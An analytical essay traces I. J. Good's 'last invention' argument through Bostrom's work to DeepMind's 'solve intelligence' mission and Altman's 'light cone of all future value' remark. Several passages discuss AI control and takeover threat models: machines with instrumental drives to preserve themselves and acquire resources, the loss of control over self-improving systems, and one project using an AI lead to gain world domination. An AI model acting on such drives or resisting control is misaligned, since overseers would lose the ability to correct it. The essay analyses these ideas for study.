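# What AI Lab Founders Mean by "Solving Intelligence" and "Capturing All Future Value"

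## What is the "last invention" idea that the founders' statements resemble?

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good published the idea that once people have built a machine that outthinks them at everything, they don't need to invent anything else. Statements by Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman resemble this idea. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described the company's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that a company that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could perhaps capture all the future value in the universe.

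Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its best-known systems include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Gemini language models. According to The Spectator's *The race to superintelligence*, Hassabis worries that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field) could be dangerous if its aims diverge from human interests. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission, in the words of Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), was to build general-purpose AI "that benefits all humanity". Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in new companies.

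### Good's argument

Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where he worked with Alan Turing and on some of the earliest electronic computers. In 1962 and 1963 he gave talks on machine intelligence, and he turned them into an essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The blog post *Good 1964*, on flyingpenguin, reprints its central passage, which runs in four steps:

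1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
4. People therefore need invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, because machines can do the rest.

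Part of this follows from Good's definition, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. It remains unknown whether anyone can build such a machine, and whether each generation will improve on the last by enough to matter.

Good made an economic argument for building an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a reply that the documentary film-maker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but said that anyone who could build it could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also thought somebody would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century,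 but nobody did.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises that an opponent could dispute individually. He distinguished three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of interest and a deliberate decision to prevent it.

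Chalmers also gave a numerical case. Suppose a machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and that every successor does the same. The next generation takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series fits into four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4). He acknowledged that physical limits would cut the series short. But the steady 10 percent gain matters more than the speed. If each gain were half the size of the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point, no matter how quickly the generations came.

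Miles Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who raised a doubt of this kind. Bengio suggested that AI research could one day hit a wall because of exponentially growing complexity, though he thought nobody knew enough to offer more than an informed guess. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. It would follow if the gains held up from one generation to the next, but his famous passage gives no reason to expect that they will.

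### A promise, a warning and a reason to hurry

People usually quote Good for the promise that if machines can do all the inventing, people can leave the search for cures and new sources of energy to them. He had put this more bluntly six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work.

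Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument fails without this condition, because machines that can invent everything are useful to people only if people get the inventions. If the machine were not docile, people would need at least one more invention, a means of controlling it, which they would have to devise without the machine's help.

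The proviso is also somewhat circular. Barrat points out that Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it. The machine would therefore already have to be under control, at least long enough to give an honest answer. In the 1959 report, Good had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

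Barrat found that writers almost always leave out the proviso. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation of Good at "the last invention that man need ever make", with a full stop and nothing to mark the omission. Others keep it, including Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge thought that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Leaving out the proviso is weak evidence of what a writer believes, since Chalmers goes on to list the end of the human race among the possible results. But readers who see only the short version get the promise without its condition.

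Good's essay opens with a reason to hurry: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this line with the Cold War. He reads Good as thinking that the nuclear arms race, pollution and war had become too hard for people to solve, and that only better thinking could save them. In 1998, in a biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

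### What Bostrom added

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, did the most to develop these remarks into a body of theory. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) kept all three of Good's elements. He repeated that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make, and found it hard to think of any problem it could not solve or at least help solve. He warned that its makers might give it a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, or build it to serve only themselves.

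Bostrom also gave a more careful argument for hurrying than Good did. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks in any case. Once it exists, it could reduce other dangers, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. A civilisation that develops the nanotechnology first has to survive both risks. He concluded that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His later paper on timing, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises, similarly recommends moving quickly to the capability, then pausing briefly to make it safe before full deployment.

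Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines how people could survive an intelligence explosion and discusses at length what happens when one project reaches superintelligence before the others.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom's historical examples suggest that leading projects tend to be a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose one AI project leads its nearest rival by six months. If the capability of both doubles every two years, the leader is about 19 percent more capable, and the rival is still a serious competitor. If capability doubles every month, as it might during an intelligence explosion, the leader is 64 times as capable as the rival.

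Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The project in the example would create a singleton if it used its six months to disable its rivals and then kept them from catching up, but not if it simply sold its system to anyone who wanted to buy it. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would also count. Bostrom thought that a good singleton could end arms races, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once. He hoped a good one could also prevent a small elite from using a technological lead, for instance in superintelligence, to appropriate enormous resources.

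Some doubted that a lead of a few months could grow into such a large advantage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply that Grace published beside her summary, observed that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the six-month example, capability would have to double about every two weeks. Christiano called such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also quotes, argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so a project has no single place to improve it all at once.

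Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI would improve. Christiano granted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, and Bostrom acknowledged that progress from human-level AI to superintelligence might be slow.

### Four ideas that can come apart

Together, Good and Bostrom offer four ideas relevant to the founders' statements. A person can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

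One idea is that building the machine is a final goal, because it would make the other problems solvable. This is Good's last-invention claim, and DeepMind's slogan comes closest to it. In an interview with Vikas Shah, *Nick Bostrom — It's the ultimate invention*, Bostrom described it as "a handing over of the baton". The claim doesn't require that only one company or country own such a machine. If Christiano is right about how technology spreads, a great many would own one.

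The idea of a single winner comes from Bostrom's work. In his famous passage, Good writes of "man", as if humanity would build the machine together and share the results, and does not mention rival builders. Anyone who expects a single winner also has a more selfish reason to hurry than Good's, because coming second may be worth nothing.

Good also does not discuss value on a cosmic scale in that passage, where he is concerned with what happens to people once machines outthink them. In 2003, however, Bostrom listed self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop, and he later used the term "cosmic endowment" for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use. Altman's remark combines value on that scale with a single owner, although many parties could divide a galaxy among them.

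The last element is the control proviso, which takes up a large part of *Superintelligence*. According to Brundage, Bostrom's treatment rests on the claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most final goals give a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. If both are true, a machine will not be docile just because it is intelligent, and somebody has to design it to be docile. Good also left open who would control the machine. He wrote that it must tell "us" how to keep it under control, and "us" could mean humanity or the machine's owners. Bostrom's answer was what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Brundage thought it a worthy principle but was not sure how much progress it represented.

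## What did DeepMind mean by solving intelligence and then everything else?

DeepMind's founders planned to build a machine that could learn whatever a human mind can learn, and then to use it mainly for science. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said the company set out in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". He said it wanted to be the first to build AGI and to apply it mainly to "solving scientific problems". The slogan is close to Good's last-invention claim if "everything else" means literally everything, but the plan is more modest and easier to defend if it means a large number of scientific problems.

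### How the wording changed

Hassabis was talking publicly about the first half of the plan, solving intelligence, in the year he founded the company. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him taking the stage in August 2010 to speak about different approaches to building AGI. The second half, using intelligence to solve everything else, is harder to date. Hassabis traces it to 2010 as well, and he was certainly using the full slogan by 2015. At a Google event that year, IBTimes UK reported, he called DeepMind "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI" and said its primary mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". He had more than 100 research scientists working on it. The comparison with the moon landings suggests that solving intelligence is one large project that a team could finish.

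In the same talk, Hassabis gave "solving intelligence" both a practical and a scientific meaning. He described AGI as a process that automatically turns unstructured information into "actionable knowledge". He also hoped that reducing intelligence to an algorithm, and comparing the result with the human mind, would help explain consciousness, creativity and dreams. Engineers could build AGI without learning much about how people think, and the rest of the plan requires only AGI. The near-term uses were much more modest than "everything else", and included better YouTube recommendations.

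The best-known version is "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". A page on the discussion site EA Forum traces it to Clemency Burton-Hill's February 2016 Observer interview with Hassabis, *The superhero of artificial intelligence*. The only real change is the word "then", which makes the order explicit.

DeepMind also used milder versions. An undated profile on the job board Escape the City, which DeepMind must have written after Google bought the company in 2014, reads "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." This is a much easier target, since a company could meet it by curing one disease, but it adds a moral condition. A company that solved every problem for its shareholders alone would have solved everything else without making the world better for most people.

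Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, a December 2019 post for DeepMind's tenth year, that the mission had always been "to unlock answers to the world's biggest questions" by understanding and recreating intelligence. Answering a question is a smaller task than solving a problem, because people may know the answer and still fail to act on it. The post kept both the scientific meaning of solving intelligence ("understanding") and the engineering one ("recreating"). Some of the achievements Hassabis listed for that year were commercial. DeepMind had predicted when hospital patients would deteriorate two days earlier than existing tests could, but it had also raised the value of Google's wind energy and helped people find apps in the Play Store.

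The most cautious version appears in DeepMind's sponsor profile for ACL 2020, a conference on language processing. There the company aimed to "find solutions to thousands of problems", with safety and ethics as the highest priority. In an undated text reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind*, the company also dropped the claim to solve everything, and aimed to "solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity".

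The official wording is still roughly the same. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's home page described the company as "committed to solving intelligence, to advance science", beside the line "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its careers page pairs solving intelligence with "widespread public benefit". In a longer account of itself, the company says it hopes that AI "helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity", which leaves room for other things to help too. "Responsibly" is the closest any of these lines comes to Good's condition that the machine be docile, although it describes the builders rather than the machine.

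The milder wording in the company's texts is weak evidence that Hassabis changed his mind. He went back to the original slogan in 2026, when he had far more to lose by sounding foolish than he did in 2010.

### The plan as an argument

Written out, the plan has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.
2. Other problems remain unsolved mainly because people lack the intelligence to solve them.
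3. Such a machine, put to work on those problems, would therefore solve them.

The first premise uses Hassabis's own definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He gave it in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. This is stricter than OpenAI's definition, which requires only the ability to do most economically valuable work. One test he proposes is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. DeepMind's early evidence that a machine could learn in a general way came from its program DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the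 raw pixels on the screen, with no instruction except to maximise the score.

Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion does not follow from it alone. Billions of human minds already exist, and they have not solved everything else. A machine that only equals one of them needs another advantage, such as running in many copies or at high speed. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a machine as good as a biochemist, each at ten times human speed. It would get 10,000 years of a biochemist's thinking every year. That would help enormously with problems that can be solved by thinking, but very little with an experiment that takes three years to run. Good's argument does not have this gap, because he defined his machine as one that surpasses every person.

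Unlike Good's explosion, however, DeepMind's plan doesn't depend on machines that design better machines. Its researchers could build a general problem-solver themselves and stop there. Hassabis told Fortune that he breaks a goal like AGI into ambitious intermediate steps, and gave AlphaGo (the program that beat a world champion at Go), AlphaFold and Gemini as examples. He told Manyika that getting to AGI might take a few more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If each generation of self-improving machines gained less than the last, as in one of Chalmers's cases, Good's explosion would fizzle out, but DeepMind's plan could still succeed.

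In another respect, DeepMind promised more than Good did. Good said that people would not need to *invent* anything further, which could be true in a world still full of unsolved problems. Doctors have had drugs that cure tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. Most of them die because they lack money, a diagnosis or a clinic, or do not finish a long course of treatment, and not because a cure has yet to be invented. A drug that works in a week would help, but the second premise is only partly true of tuberculosis.

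Hassabis is more careful about this when he explains how DeepMind chooses its problems. He told Manyika that a problem suits present techniques if it meets three conditions:

- It amounts to a search through a vast number of combinations.
- There is enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can generate more.
- There is a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a physical system.

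He thinks many problems meet these conditions, and among them DeepMind looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solution opens up whole branches of research. But much of "everything else" fails the third condition. No score exists that both sides in a war would accept, or that a government could use to decide how to divide spending between the old and the young. Hassabis was describing the techniques of the day, and a true AGI might not need these conditions, since people deal with badly defined problems all the time, though often through decades of argument.

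### Proteins, drugs and proofs

AlphaFold is the best evidence for the plan. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had been trying for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. According to Hassabis and Manyika, an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes, too many to check one by one. A computer checking a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

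AlphaFold learned which shapes are plausible for which chains from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had already worked out. It could then propose a structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. In a year, DeepMind used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science, more than 1,300 times as many as people had measured, and published them for free with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis told Fortune that more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

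This supports the second premise, since biologists largely lacked a way of searching. They knew what they were looking for and could check an answer in the laboratory. Yet DeepMind also needed those 150,000 structures, which had taken biologists thirty to forty years and very expensive equipment to determine, and Hassabis says they were "just about enough". DeepMind also didn't follow its own order of work, because it built AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts molecular structures, years before anyone thought AGI had arrived. AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can solve important scientific problems, but much weaker evidence that people must solve intelligence first.

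AlphaFold 2, which solved the fifty-year-old problem in 2020, gives a static snapshot of a protein, but real proteins move and change shape as they meet other molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact in pairs with other proteins, DNA, RNA, and ligands, the smaller molecules that bind to proteins. A living cell, however, depends on cascades of interactions among many molecules at once. Hassabis would like to model one of these cascades next, and then perhaps a simple cell such as yeast.

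Knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of developing a drug. Hassabis told Fortune that it takes ten years on average to go from understanding a drug's target to having a drug ready for the market. The process costs billions of dollars, and only about 10 percent of drugs succeed. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of AlphaFold and aims to "solve all disease". It builds further systems to predict where a compound will bind to a protein and what the compound will do once bound. In February 2026 it had about 17 drug programmes, with Eli Lilly and Novartis as partners, and planned eventually to run hundreds. Some cancer drugs were in early pre-clinical testing, before any trials in people, and Hassabis hoped to move towards clinical trials by the end of the year if the results were good.

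This is not slow by industry standards, but it is a long way from solving all disease. Hassabis says that searching for a drug by computer is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in the laboratory. But if search and design take four of the ten years, and trials and approval take six, then using AI to cut the four years to almost nothing would make the whole process less than twice as fast.

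A higher success rate could matter more. At 10 percent, a company has to run an average of ten programmes for every drug that works, and at 50 percent it has to run two. Better predictions could raise the success rate without shortening any trial. But a good number of Isomorphic's drugs would have to go through trials to show whether they fail less often.

Mathematics looks very different from medicine, because mathematicians don't need to wait for patients to recover and can check a proof without a laboratory. Hassabis told Manyika that Gemini Deep Think, a DeepMind model, had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. Contest problems already have known answers, so the result is better evidence that a machine can reason about mathematics than that it can settle open questions.

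Somebody also has to find the questions worth answering. Hassabis said in the same interview that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that AI lacked the ability to come up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Good's machine was supposed to do all of people's work for them, so a machine that only answers questions would fall short of it.

### When ideas are no longer scarce

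If AI speeds up thinking, the other parts of science take up a larger share of the time. For example, a laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight adds two to its backlog each month. If AI lets it think of twenty and test ten, the backlog grows by ten a month, even though the laboratory tests a quarter more than before. It may also test better hypotheses if AI helps it choose. A longer backlog would therefore not mean that science had slowed down, but it would count against a simple version of the second premise, in which problems are solved as fast as machines can think about them.

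Some problems also have no quick, reliable test for a proposed answer. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, but there is no comparable way to check whether a city should build a tram line. People disagree about what a good answer would be, and may not know for twenty years whether they chose well. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well AI will do on the parts of "everything else" where answers are hard to check.

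Hassabis answers the worry about untested hypotheses by arguing that better AI can speed up testing too. He told Manyika that for more than twenty years he has dreamed of a simulated cell realistic enough to experiment on. Researchers could run experiments perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, and use the laboratory only to confirm the results.

This is a serious answer, at least for biology, though a simulated cell wouldn't help with the tram line. It would shrink the backlog because a scientist could discard most bad hypotheses on a computer in an afternoon. But a simulation is useful only as far as it matches real cells, and checking that requires measuring real cells. AlphaFold could learn from decades of careful measurement of single proteins, while a model of a whole cell would have to get many interacting parts right together. Drugs would still need trials in people,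 as Hassabis says.

The second premise holds for many questions in mathematics and for protein structure, and partly for drugs. It fails where the obstacle is money, time or disagreement, unless AI can remove those obstacles too. An AI that made everyone much richer would remove some financial obstacles, but it could not make patients recover sooner than their bodies allow.

### The mission since 2025

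Hassabis has sometimes stretched "everything else" well beyond science. In June 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported his claim that AGI would allow people to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030". This is the scale of Bostrom's cosmic endowment, although Hassabis did not suggest that a single company would own the result. Colonising the galaxy would also plainly take more than intelligence, since a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 40 years to reach even the nearest star. The word "beginning" makes the claim less absurd, because a launch is much easier than an arrival, but 2030 is still very early.

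On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI was close at hand and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (ANI, 2026) quotes Hassabis as wanting "the time and space to focus on the big picture".

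The change seems to divide the old slogan between two people, with Kavukcuoglu in charge of building the intelligence and Hassabis free to work on its uses. Hassabis presented it that way, and it fits his long interest in medicine. Given the timing, a less flattering explanation is also possible, and the two may both be true. Nolan notes that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and that several leading researchers, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left Google for its rivals.

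"Close at hand" was a marked change of tone. In the interview with Manyika earlier the same year, Hassabis had said that existing systems were not close to AGI because they lacked true creativity and made elementary mistakes. On 16 September 2026, he, Manyika and Legg launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI and its effects on society. Their opening essay defines AGI much as Hassabis had. They concede that present systems still fail at some basic tasks but "expect those gaps to be closed soon", according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

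The same essay brings back Good's proviso about control, which the original plan could do without. It raises concerns about a possible loss of control over "future self-improving systems". Constantin adds that in August a DeepMind executive had linked spending on AI to machines that improve themselves. A lab that expects to build such machines needs some version of Good's proviso, more urgently than a lab whose machine stays at the human level.

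The phrase "intelligence explosion" has returned too, with a different meaning. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents that together are more capable than any one model. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, as they think earlier leaps in the history of life were. Good imagined one machine designing a better one. If Bratton and colleagues are right, there may be no first ultraintelligent machine, and keeping control would mean governing a network of agents and people. The Institute warns readers not to take its essays as Google's official view, so this is a sign of what people at the company are discussing rather than a new mission.

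The Institute's choice of subjects is also evidence of what its founders now think AGI can solve. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that the Institute's directors want a broad debate to reach a consensus on the challenges society faces. One of the first essays, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, assesses eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption that AI may cause. Another, by Stephen Cave, argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. A very capable machine could help with both, for example by forecasting how each policy would affect wages, but people would still have to agree on whose losses they were willing to accept.

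## What did Sam Altman say about the light cone of all future value?

DeepMind's slogan leaves open who would own the benefits of solving intelligence. In a 2019 public conversation with Connie Loizos, the journalist behind the venture capital newsletter and event series StrictlyVC, Sam Altman said that no single group of investors should own them.

### The remark and its setting

*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes the remark. Altman told Loizos that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, and tried, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He continued, "And that is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

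The letter dates the quotation to 2020, but its footnote cites the 45:34 mark of a video that Loizos posted on 18 May 2019. The 2019 date is right, and the difference matters because OpenAI was changing quickly. In March 2019 it had set up a company that could take money from investors, with a cap on their returns. When the video was posted, OpenAI had not yet announced its partnership with Microsoft, and ChatGPT was more than three years away.

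The organisers' description of the event, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman in conversation with StrictlyVC* (2023), calls OpenAI a "capped-profit" company and mentions a long discussion of its mission and the criticism it faced. Altman's remark fits that context because it gives a reason to limit what investors can earn. He also said that the problem was specific to AGI. Investors in a start-up that writes a better payroll program, for example, can keep all the profit without gaining control over anyone's future.

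Altman also said that OpenAI had informally promised its investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. This applies Good's last-invention claim to one company's finances, because the machine people built would then invent the business plan. In practice, people had to start working on the business plan before they had such a machine. The promise came up again when Loizos interviewed Altman in January 2023. By then outside developers had found uses for the models OpenAI offered them, but OpenAI had not quite worked out how to make money from the models, according to Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, a machine-made summary.

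According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Loizos also told Altman in 2023 that his listeners at the earlier event had thought he was being "sort of hyperbolic" when he was "dead serious". Her account is useful because she was on the stage with him, but she was talking about his predictions in general, not about the light cone.

Altman's claim was extreme even for OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain* also records that, a month before the 2019 event, Greg Brockman said whoever built AGI could create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". The most valuable companies were then worth about a trillion dollars. A hundred times that is roughly what the world produces in a year, so Brockman's claim was still on the scale of one planet's economy.

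### What a light cone is

The future light cone of an event is every place and time that a signal sent from that event could reach at or below the speed of light. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a signal that leaves Earth today can get there within five years but not within three. Our future light cone therefore includes the star as it will be in five years, but not as it will be in three. Physicists call the region a cone because it widens steadily from a single point on a graph with distance along the bottom and time up the side.

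Since nothing travels faster than light, the cone contains everything anyone can affect from now on. Altman's wording was loose, because a light cone is defined for a place and a moment rather than for "value". He presumably meant all the value a civilisation starting from Earth could ever create. The phrase "in the universe" overstates this, since most of the universe is out of reach.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains why a signal can reach only galaxies within a finite distance. If space were not expanding, a signal would eventually reach any galaxy. Gravity holds small groups of galaxies together, but the space between groups is expanding, and dark energy is speeding up the expansion. In the long run, distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years. A signal to a very distant galaxy is like an ant walking along a rubber band that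 somebody keeps stretching faster and faster. The ant always moves forward but may never reach the end.

Light that leaves Earth now can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. Ord estimates that this region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Astronomers can see out to 46.4 billion light years because light from those regions set off towards us long ago, when everything was closer together. The reachable sphere has about 36 percent of the visible sphere's radius and therefore less than 5 percent of its volume (0.36³ ≈ 0.047), so over 95 percent of the galaxies people can observe are already beyond anyone's influence.

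All this is an upper limit. Spacecraft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a tenth as far in every direction, and so a thousandth of the matter. About 98 percent of the reachable matter is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. The limit also depends on the standard model of cosmology. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies would have no fixed limit, though a civilisation that kept spreading would eventually meet other civilisations.

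### What the cosmic endowment could be worth

The argument that reachable stars are valuable, and not merely reachable, comes from Bostrom's work on the cosmic endowment. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calls it "our great common endowment" and tries to calculate what people lose for each moment they leave it unused.

His more cautious estimate looks only at the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own:

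1. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars.
2. An advanced civilisation could support about 10^10 people around an average star, slightly more than live on Earth today.
3. The supercluster could therefore hold 10^23 people at once.
4. If each of them lives for a century, which is about 3 billion seconds, then every second of delay costs around 3 × 10^13 lives. Bostrom puts it at over ten trillion.

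The second number is the weakest, because Bostrom simply supposes it and nobody has supported even one person around another star. But the conclusion barely depends on it, since a figure a thousand times smaller would still leave room for 10^20 people. Bostrom's other estimate, which is far larger, assumes that computers could run human minds and that machinery around a single star could perform 10^42 operations a second, against 10^17 for a brain. That gives 10^25 minds per star and, in total, 10^38 lives per century.

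The estimate also assumes that the lives would be worth living, that a good life counts for as much in a million years as it does now, and that it is a loss if a person who could have existed never does. Many people reject the last assumption. Bostrom concludes that they should care less about distant galaxies unless people alive today might survive to enjoy them.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures suggest that delay wastes even less. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, but it would take some 50 million years to lose 1 percent of the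 reachable volume.

A company that expects a single winner is in a different position, because it could lose the whole endowment by finishing a month late, even though humanity would lose almost nothing from the delay. The light cone is a reason to hurry only for someone who cares which group gets it.

### What "capture" would require

A company creates value when people gain from what it makes, and captures the part of that value it keeps. Altman has used "capture" in this ordinary business sense. In Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, he said he hoped OpenAI's work would enable $300 trillion of value for other companies and that OpenAI would "capture some of that value" too.

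Companies normally capture only some of the value they create, and capturing all of it would be very strange. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft in human history* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who cites estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely values the company at $30.9 trillion. That would make it by far the most valuable company in history, even though it would have captured less than 3 percent of Korinek's lowest estimate.

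To capture all future value instead of a few percent of it, a company would first have to be the only winner. If three companies built AGI within a year of one another, they would have to compete on price, and their customers would keep much of the gain. Altman said "if we're successful" and "maybe", so he treated a single winner as a possibility. He has since moved further from the idea. According to Video Highlight's summary of the 2023 interview, he hoped for several AGIs so that no single organisation would become too powerful. OpenAI later said that its capped-profit structure had made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed possible, but not in a world with many.

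The winner's lead would also have to last, which is harder than it sounds, even for a company with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a company sends out probes at 50 percent of the speed of light, and a rival follows a year later at 51 percent. The rival catches up after 50 years, when both have covered about 25 light years, and from then on it gets everywhere first. To stay ahead, the company would have to keep improving faster than its rivals or stop them from launching. When Altman says "could capture," he takes a lasting lead for granted. Yet in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he expected the road to AGI to be a power struggle and the pressure on OpenAI to grow as AGI came closer, so he evidently expects others to compete.

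An owner also needs some way to enforce a claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space. Governments could change the treaty, but they can't change the limit set by the speed of light. Ord points out that a spacecraft can reach a place and send a message back only if the place is within about 8.2 billion light years, half the reachable distance. That region holds around 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. A company could send probes to the other 18 billion, but it would never hear back from them or collect any income. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off every group of galaxies from every other, so an owner in one group will be unable to affect anything in another.

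A company could still decide what the probes do when they arrive. It might design them to build what its founders wanted, without supervision, for billions of years. This would be more like writing a constitution than owning shares, and Ord warns that the aims of such a civilisation could drift until its founders would no longer recognise them.

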